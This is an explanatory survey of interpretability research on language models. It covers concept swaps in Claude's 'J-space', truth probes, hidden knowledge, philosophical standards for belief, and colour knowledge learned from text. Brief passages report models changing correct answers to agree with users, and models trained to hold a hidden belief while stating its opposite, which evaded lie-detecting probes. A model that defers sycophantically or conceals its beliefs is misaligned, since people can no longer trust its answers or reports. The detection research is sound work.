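An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku provides causal evidence that languages can share representations within a model. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found shared features for smallness and for opposites across the three languages, and separate features for the language of the answer. When they replaced the representation of "small" with one of "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Because the experiment tested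 common words rather than rare facts, it does not show that everything Claude learns in one language is available in the others.

Language also affects what people remember. In a 2007 experiment, the psychologists Viorica Marian and Margarita Kaushanskaya asked people who spoke both Mandarin and English to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. People were more likely to think of the Statue of Liberty when asked in English, and of a statue of Mao when asked in Mandarin. The language influenced which memory came to mind first, but a fluent bilingual can usually explain in one language what they read in the other. Models seem to do this less reliably. When a model fails because it can't translate a name, it differs from people only in degree, since a person who doesn't recognise a foreign name will fail too. Models would differ in kind if they had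 to learn each fact separately in every language, but the shared features in Claude are evidence against that as a general rule.

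## Whether one internal representation serves many questions

If Claude uses one representation of "small" for questions in English, French and Chinese, it may also use one representation of France for questions about its capital, language and continent. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models. They changed the concept the model was working with, kept the question the same, and recorded which answers changed. Their results are the most direct evidence that a model can use one representation for many questions. But they also found tasks for which the model uses the same information in another form.

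### Finding the words a model is ready to say

The researchers first had to find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as France. Geva and colleagues had read words from a model's middle layers by treating each vector as if it came from the final layer. This works poorly in earlier layers because later layers still transform the vector. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for how those layers usually transform it.

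Suppose a researcher makes a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and later ones. A table called a Jacobian records how strongly each number in the earlier vector affects each number in a final vector. The J-lens averages these tables over 1,000 short passages:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all passages and all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

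To read a vector h from layer ℓ, the researchers multiply it by this average table, then convert the result into words in the same way as the model converts its final vector:

lens(h) = softmax( U · norm( J(ℓ) · h ) )

Here norm rescales the vector, U is the model's table for scoring every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that h tends to make the model output, either next or later in the text. Averaging matters because a vector might make "France" more likely in one passage for reasons specific to that passage.

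Multiplying U by J(ℓ) gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, called its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of all sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the J-lens gives meaningful words from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier layers give mostly noise, and later layers mainly give the next token. The J-lens also misses concepts whose names take more than one token, such as "blackmail", because only single tokens have J-lens vectors.

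### Exchanging France for China

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each J-lens vector an activation contains, then exchange the two amounts. If V holds the two J-lens vectors and c holds the two amounts,

new h = h + V · (swapped c − c)

The rest of the activation stays the same. Suppose the three numbers in a vector measure France, China and everything else, in that order. The swap turns (4, 1, 7) into (1, 4, 7). A swap at double strength makes twice the change, which gives (−2, 7, 7).

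The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences about France's capital, the language most people there speak, and its continent. They made the same swap each time, replacing France with China at every position and across a band of middle layers. The model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that a question about currency produced "Yuan".

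The researchers repeated the test with four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts, so there were 12 ways to replace one with another. Each also had four types of question, which made 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 trials across the four categories. A trial succeeded if the right answer for the new concept became the model's most likely answer. This happened in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

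At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. The other 34 successes came from months and, less often, animals. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector. Countries were the most strongly present, and number words the least. In the invented example, if a vector contained 0.2 of "three" and 0.1 of "four", exchanging those amounts would change almost nothing.

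Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a way that doesn't line up with the words "three" and "four". Under either explanation, the failure doesn't show that the model has a separate copy of each number for each type of question.

A single shared representation of the country is the simpler explanation for the swap's effect on Claude's answers, but the result doesn't rule out a separate copy for each kind of question. Anthropic argues that with separate copies, the swap would have changed at most one of the four answers. However, the J-lens averages over many contexts, so its vector for France could overlap with several copies, and one swap could change them all.

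The questions also share a subject, but the model may not store the facts about that subject together. It could use one representation of France to look up the country's capital and its language in different parts of the weights. Replacing that representation with one of China would then change both answers, even though the facts are stored separately.

The test also doesn't compare producing an answer with judging one, because every example is a sentence for the model to complete and none is a yes-or-no question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" A similar test with bananas would swap "banana" for "strawberry" and ask both "What colour is it?" and "Is it yellow?" If both answers changed, the two questions would share at least a representation of the fruit.

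### From spiders to ants

In the France test, the prompt named the country, but in other tests the model had to infer the concept. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completed with "8". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6".

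They tried this on 50 two-step questions, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the expected new answer for 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Lindsey and colleagues had already changed an earlier Claude model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California. The new experiment shows that a direction calculated from unrelated text can have a similar effect on many questions.

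One objection is that the J-lens vector for "spider" might already partly encode "8". Swapping it for "ant" would then supply the answer "6" directly, and the model would not need to look up how many legs an ant has. To check, the researchers compared this concept swap with a direct swap of the two answers. If the concept swap worked only by supplying the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap typically took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that later layers used the swapped-in concept to find the answer.

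The control matters for the France test too, because a vector for China could partly represent "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" at the same time. The timing result makes this less likely, but that result comes from the two-step questions, not the France test.

Neel Nanda could not confirm this part of the result in another model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports his tests in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses invited by Anthropic. For two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects this was because his questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations may be closely related. He also failed to reproduce the results for arithmetic and poetry, but succeeded with questions in several languages. He finds the evidence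 from Claude convincing overall. For two-step facts, though, the case for a shared intermediate representation is much stronger in Claude than in Qwen.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a concept had to be swapped in the J-space to change the answer, or whether swapping any representation of it would work. They built a second representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it, then split this into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%. This fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values, so most of the outside part's effect passed through the J-space.

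### Tasks that the swap doesn't affect

The researchers also looked for uses of a piece of information that a swap would leave unchanged. They chose passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" and set several tasks:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
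| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If the model had judged the passage by the swapped representation, the French sentence should no longer have stood out. Across eight passages, the swap changed answers to the first four kinds of question on almost every trial but had little effect on the other two tasks.

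The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all the tasks, including the two that the swap hardly affected. This is a dissociation, like the one seen in the patient K.R.

In a second experiment, the information wasn't in the J-space until the model needed to report it. Claude can continue a passage with line breaks at roughly the right width, so it must track how many characters fit on a line. While it wrote, no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

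So the model can represent the same information in at least two ways while it processes a text, one for keeping lines the right width and one for answering questions about them. The second may depend on the first, because when someone asks for the length, it must reach the J-space from another part of the model, and the representation that controls line breaks is an obvious source.

The two kinds of representation can also conflict. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" became much stronger in the J-space, but the output of a probe on the rest of the activations barely changed. That output changed strongly when the model read real Python.

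Even two questions about the same clues can depend on the J-space to different degrees. In one test, a sentence hinted at France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers removed the J-lens vector for France from the early part of the layers where the J-space is active. The model could still name the country, but when asked to name a country the sentence was *not* describing, it became about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. The early representation therefore seems to help the model avoid the obvious answer.

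### Is recalling a simple fact automatic?

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", by analogy with things people do without deliberate thought. They include one-step factual recall among these tasks, and Anthropic also says the J-space isn't involved in "recalling simple facts". But completing "The capital of France is" looks like one-step recall, and swaps in the J-space usually changed answers to questions about countries.

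Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish replacing a representation from removing it. Claude may also represent France outside the J-space and be able to retrieve "Paris" from that representation. Removing France from the J-space would then do little harm, but replacing it with China could still override the representation outside, much as an edit to one layer's weights may override other layers.

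This does not explain what happened when the researchers removed much of the J-space. At each position, across a range of layers, they deleted the ten strongest J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and on SQuAD, where the answers are contained in a passage. On two-step questions, the strongest version of the deletion reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. But its performance on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, also fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, which is surprising if simple facts don't need the J-space.

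Trivia questions may be less simple than they look, because they often describe a person or thing without naming it, and the model has to identify it before it can find the answer. The researchers group TriviaQA with tasks that require recall or writing based on something the model has inferred, which is consistent with this.

Alternatively, the J-space may matter more for producing an answer than for recognising one, which would resemble the separation between computing and checking that Kamath and colleagues proposed after the banana experiment. MMLU and SQuAD both include the right answer in the prompt, whereas TriviaQA does not, but the tests also differ in subject, difficulty and answer length. A better comparison would use the same facts in open and multiple-choice questions, with and without an intermediate step, and remove the J-space each time.

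Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an automatic task in a language model could be defined as one that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, calling a task automatic describes the result of an experiment but can't explain it. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

### How the J-space resembles human conscious access

Gurnee and colleagues designed their tests around global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain conscious access in people. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel, mostly separately and without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. A person can then talk about it, reason with it and use it for an unfamiliar task. The researchers apply the theory only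 to these abilities and take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop a neuron-based version of the theory, responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They call the discovery of the J-space "a landmark in consciousness research". They see close parallels in its limited capacity, its broad connections to the rest of the model, and its use of one representation for many purposes. They also compare the line-width experiment with how people can bring normally automatic information into awareness when a task requires it.

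Dehaene and Naccache are more cautious about other similarities. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, and brain activity near the threshold of awareness settles into one of two states. They call this ignition and proposed tests for it in Claude. In a later experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activations usually settled close to one country or the other. This looks like ignition, though the brain amplifies and sustains the signal through feedback loops, while a transformer passes it forward through a fixed number of layers.

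How Claude's capacity compares with people's depends on what researchers count. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. However, several vectors can belong to one idea, such as "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six remained in the J-space across all its layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it held a topic in mind while doing mental arithmetic, the result appeared near the top of the J-lens lists in 72% of trials instead of 95%. Both Claude and people therefore have limits, but Dehaene and Naccache say it is still unclear how similar those limits are.

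The J-space may also lack the structure of a real workspace. In another of the invited commentaries, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that some of the model's representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but point out that these could reach the rest of the model through many unrelated mechanisms. A workspace would have shared rules for what enters it and where that content goes. They find signs of such rules in the J-space's limited capacity and in certain attention heads that mainly copy J-space content between positions, but do not find this evidence conclusive. The paper also does not show that Claude has separate specialised systems for a workspace to connect.

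Global workspace theory also concerns which information is available at a given moment, and explains little about how it is stored long term. A person may know thousands of facts about France without thinking of any of them, and the theory is compatible with each fact being stored once or several times. The J-space consists of activations, so it too contains only what the model is using as it processes a text. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude, unlike a person, keeps no lasting memory of a conversation.

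## Signals of truth inside a model, and whether they amount to belief

Changing a model's representation of France changes its answers about France, but a model's answers may not match the information it contains. For example, it may agree with a user's mistake that it would otherwise have corrected. Researchers have therefore looked for an internal state that separates the statements a model takes to be true from those it takes to be false, regardless of its output. They have found signals that do this well for simple statements, but they disagree about how general these signals are. Philosophers disagree about whether any such signal would be a belief.

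### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers give a model many statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They record the vector h at the end of each statement in one layer, then look for a direction w that separates the true statements from the false ones. If μ is the average of all these vectors, the probe's estimate of the probability that a new statement is true is

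p = σ( w · (h − μ) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. One simple choice for w is the average vector for true statements minus the average vector for false ones.

Suppose, in an invented example, that each vector has two numbers, and that the true statements average (3, 1) and an equal number of false statements average (1, 1). Then μ is (2, 1) and w is (2, 0). A new statement with the vector (2.5, 4) differs from μ by (0.5, 3), which gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1 and a probability of 0.73. A statement with the vector (1, 0) gives −2 and a probability of 0.12.

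This procedure may find a property that merely accompanies truth in the training statements, rather than truth itself. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier team's probes, which were small neural networks, for a Llama model with 33 billion weights. The probes correctly classified 81–83% of statements about science, a topic left out of their training. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37–41% of the time, worse than guessing. Accuracy on the negated versions rose to only 53–60% when the probes were trained on the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies.

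### Truth and familiar combinations of words

The probes may have been detecting whether the words in a statement belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do even when the statement contains a "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with many of their opposites. They found evidence of a feature for this kind of word association as well as one for truth.

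In the model with 13 billion weights, the direction that pointed towards truth for statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" pointed towards falsehood for their "smaller than" counterparts. In the model with 70 billion weights, one direction pointed towards truth for both kinds. The 13-billion model showed a similar change across its layers as it processed statements about cities. The truth directions for the original and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and the same in later layers.

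Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models, and perhaps later layers, represent more abstract properties. A feature for close association would help identify true statements about where cities are, but among negated statements it would pick out the false ones, whereas a feature for truth would work for both.

They also checked that the probes weren't just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did poorly on several sets of statements. But in the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, in both forms, correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words. True statements of these two kinds seem to share little apart from their truth, or something close to it such as being widely accepted.

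A truth signal is a pattern of activations, so it does not show how the weights store a fact. It may just be the result of checking the statement.

### How far the signal extends

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that models have a truth signal for simple facts, but finds that the signal changes with the layer, the task and the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on statements about cities scored close to 0 on the negated versions, because they almost always ranked the false statements above the true ones. Probes at the middle layers worked on both the original and the negated statements.

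Layer depth can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. They also used a different model and type of probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, which fits Marks and Tegmark's results.

The signal weakened when a statement required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. The model's activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but in a form the second probe could not detect.

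Adding the question "Is the following correct?" also changed the signal. For simple facts, the truth direction found with the question was almost at right angles to the one found without it. Yet a probe trained on one-step sums scored 0.96 on facts about cities without a question and 1.0 with one.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that models have some truth directions that work for many subjects and others that work for only one. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all of these together, including the changed answers, did well on each.

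The researchers call the changed answers lies. But a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may be treating that person's opinion as evidence. If so, its new answer is not a lie, and a good truth probe should not flag it as one.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. The models' written reasoning confirmed the belief. Probes had detected lies fairly well when a prompt told models to lie, but they did much worse on these models. A judge that read the models' reasoning was right 82% of the time, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to choose the models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

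Even for simple facts, truth can be harder to detect inside a model when a statement is written in an unusual form. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements with typos, in unusual word orders and in other languages. They trained new probes on each altered set, so the probes did not have to transfer from normal text, but the probes still did worse as the text became less like ordinary writing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own true-or-false judgements deteriorated faster than the probes did.

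False answers can also resemble true ones inside a model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. For one type of false answer, the activations overlapped so much with those for correct answers that standard detection methods failed. This overlap is not evidence against the model having beliefs, since a person who is sincerely mistaken also believes they are right.

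### Facts that a model rarely or never states

A probe might also find facts that a model fails to give when asked. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score / all pairs

The scores can come from the model's output, such as the probability of producing an answer or of judging it true, or from a probe on its activations. If the probe gives a higher average K than every output-based method, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

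They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected 1,000 random answers from the model, and added the correct answer if it had not appeared. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It is difficult because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

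| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

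Across all the questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues describe such cases as perfect knowledge, which is too strong a term. A perfect ranking requires only that the correct answers score higher than the others. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo" a score of just 0.080. A person who thinks an answer is probably wrong, but more likely to be right than the alternatives, would not usually claim to know it.

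*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most seemingly hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output. In its main test, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked statements almost as well as a probe did. The probe's advantage was 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion weights and 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models gave wrong answers mainly because their cutoff between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

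A misplaced line can't explain the results from *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores. A bigger problem for them is that, when models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of an answer's text predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe with the model's first choices as correct examples and randomly sampled answers as incorrect ones, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise first choices. The gap of 40% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of these models' hidden knowledge. The gap is also consistent with the evidence that models can often recognise facts they fail to produce.

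### Why a probe can find information that the model does not use

A model's activations can contain information that researchers can read but the model does not use, much as a tree's rings record past droughts without controlling how the tree responds to the next one. Researchers train a probe on the right answers, so it can learn to detect a pattern in the activations that no later layer of the model responds to.

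Marks and Tegmark tested for this by adding a truth direction to the model's activations as it read a false statement about a Spanish word, or subtracting it for a true one. The model then had to label the statement. On their scale, 0 means that the change had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. They found two directions from the same statements about cities, using different methods. Both classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion model their effects were very different:

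| How the researchers found the direction | False treated as true | True treated as false |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe training (logistic regression) | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |

A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Even the intervention is imperfect evidence about truth, because a direction based on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 despite being a poor guide to truth in general.

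Ying and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller Llama model. Most directions specific to one subject slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, but the general truth direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may combine the specific ones in a way that a probe can detect but the model does not use.

A model can also contain information about both the right answer and a different answer that it goes on to give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes one probe that identified correct options more often than the model chose them, and another that predicted the model's choice, often with over 90% accuracy.

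A probe may not depend on anything particular to the model it reads. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, classifiers that read the model's own activations did no better than classifiers that read another model's. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right.

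### What would make a signal a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it stays the same when the wording changes, and it follows logic. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France.
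- Uniformity: the model records truth in the same way for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it decides what to write.

Accuracy alone is not enough, because in any practical test the true statements are also the ones that are easy to confirm online, and a signal could be tracking either property. Coherence is not enough either, since a signal that tracks what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent. The truth signals for simple facts do well on accuracy and, in larger models, fairly well on coherence. They do less well on uniformity, as the results with counting show.

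Use is the least tested condition. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If a researcher reverses the truth signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should stop recommending the umbrella. The experiment with Spanish words changed only whether the model labelled a statement true or false, which is a much narrower effect.

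Uniformity seems less essential than the other three. Herrmann and Levinstein include it largely because a uniform signal would let researchers read a model's beliefs on new subjects. They accept that a model without such a signal could still have beliefs in some sense. For example, a model might well believe that bananas are yellow and that 7 + 8 = 15 even if it recorded the two beliefs in different ways.

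On a dispositional account, to believe something is to tend to speak, act and react in certain ways, and no particular internal record is required. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example was that someone who believes the ice is thin skates warily and warns other people, as well as saying that it is thin. A model would believe that bananas are yellow if it behaved accordingly across a wide enough range of tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can show whether a model has beliefs, because its behaviour is mostly text and researchers can't reward it for honesty as they can reward a person. But text can provide varied evidence. For example, after a baking temperature was implanted in some models, they used it when writing code for an oven.

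The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to describe models in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he sets the challenge of "thought logging", or recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. Truth probes fall well short of this because they can indicate how a model classifies a statement that researchers give it, but not which propositions it is relying on during another task.

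Others deny that models have beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they came to track the truth as a result. Training a model to predict text could similarly lead it to track the truth, since true information helps to predict much of that text. This reply shows only that a model could have beliefs, and showing that a particular model has them requires evidence about its internal states and behaviour.

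### Human beliefs are fragmented too

Some people doubt that models believe anything because models contradict themselves so often, but people can also hold inconsistent beliefs. In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were in fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations.

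The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that describing a person's state of mind requires specifying which information is available for which purpose. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet agree at once that "dreamt" does, because the information is available for checking the word but not for producing it. A model that recognises an answer it never gives is in a similar position, so this pattern alone does not show that the model has no beliefs.

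The range of things a piece of information can influence is a better test of belief than consistency. A perfectly consistent book has no more beliefs than Josh Batson's self-contradicting one, because its pages can't affect one another. Lewis's belief about the railway could guide him when he gave directions, drew a map or chose a route, even if he ignored it at other times. If a state inside a model affected only its answer to one wording of one question about bananas, there would be little reason to call that state a belief. The experiments that exchanged France for China are evidence that Claude's information about countries is not this limited.

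It also matters whether a model revises its conflicting answers when it is shown them together. Once Lewis considered his three beliefs side by side, he could see that they could not all be true. If a model showed no tendency to revise either of two contradictory answers, or anything that followed from them, and this happened with most facts, including simple ones, that would be a much deeper difference from people than the contradictions themselves.

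Whether the correction lasts is less important. A model begins each new conversation with the same weights, so it may repeat a mistake that was corrected in an earlier one. A person who cannot form new memories might also repeat a corrected mistake, and we would not conclude that they have no beliefs.

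## What models learn about colour from text

We can ask what information a model's internal states contain without deciding whether they count as beliefs. Colour is a useful test because most people learn that bananas are yellow partly by looking at them, while a model trained only on text has to learn it from what people write, and they don't often mention it.

### Why text is a poor guide to the colour of bananas

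People usually leave out what their readers already know, so they mention unusual facts more often, and obvious facts less often, than we would expect from how common those facts are. Researchers call this reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a large collection of digitised books in which "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana".

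Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours, and compared the ratings with the colours mentioned in the books. Objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, had a colour word in front of them in only 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20.3% for objects such as cars, which can be almost any colour. For only 44% of the single-colour objects, the colour mentioned most often was the usual one.

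GPT-2 and other early text-only models did no better. The researchers had them complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ..." and, for each object, counted whichever wording gave the best result. Even so, the best model from each of three families chose the usual colour for only 34–43% of single-colour objects. The models' judgements were also closer to the colours mentioned in text than to the crowdworkers' ratings.

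These results are now mostly of historical interest, because later models can even rate how well particular shades suit an object. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, used students' ratings of how strongly they associated 71 shades with 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". GPT-4 rated the same combinations, but received each shade as a hex code, the format web pages use to specify colours (white is #FFFFFF).

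For each concept, the researchers correlated GPT-4's 71 ratings with the students' average ratings. The correlation averaged 0.71 across concepts and ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. When the researchers divided the students into two groups, the groups' averages correlated at 0.93 after a standard correction, so GPT-4 was a good but imperfect guide to people's ratings.

GPT-4 did best on concepts that people associate strongly with only a few colours. Given reporting bias, we would expect the opposite, because writers mention the colours of such things least often. GPT-4 did worse on the other concepts partly because the students agreed less about them, so it had a less reliable standard to match. Still, the bias that misled GPT-2 does not seem to have seriously hindered GPT-4.

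Text contains other clues to an object's colour. A shop may describe a dress as banana yellow, and Mukherjee and colleagues point out that web page code often puts exact shades close to related words. Models that also learn from pictures have a further advantage. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that these models can learn the colour and the fruit separately and combine them, because yellow looks much the same on a banana as on a taxi. Reporting bias is more harmful for ideas that don't combine so easily, such as "before". A scene before a game looks very different from one before an exam, so pictures of one do little to help a model recognise the other.

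### Comparing how colours relate to one another

Someone who knows about colour knows how colours relate, for example, that orange is more like red than like blue. To compare this knowledge in two systems, researchers make a table for each one showing how different every pair of colours is, then correlate the two tables. Here is an invented example with three colours, in which the person rates differences from 0 to 7 and the models rate them from 0 to 100.

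| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Red and blue | 6 | 80 | 90 |
| Orange and blue | 7 | 90 | 75 |

Because the scales differ, it makes sense to compare the order of the pairs rather than the numbers. If n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two tables, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

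Model A puts the pairs in the same order as the person, so every d is 0 and the correlation is 1. Model B reverses the last two pairs, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

The method also works when one table comes from ratings and the other from a model's activations. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues applied it to 18 colour words, which form 153 pairs, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). One table held the similarities between a model's vectors for the words. The other came from CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people.

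All three of the early text-only models they tested showed some agreement with CIELAB, which disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. But it was weak. The best layer of Google's BERT reached a correlation of 0.26 with words taken from ordinary sentences, while a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector reached 0.23. (They used a different rank correlation, which usually gives lower values than the one above.)

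Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, showed that two tables can be highly correlated and still differ greatly. They removed the colour names from both tables and had a program match the colours using only the differences between colours within each table. In the invented example, two of Model A's colours are close together, so the program would match the third to the person's blue. The person thinks red is closer to blue than orange is, so the program would match red to whichever of Model A's other two colours is closer to blue, and all three matches would be correct. With Model B, the same method would confuse red with orange.

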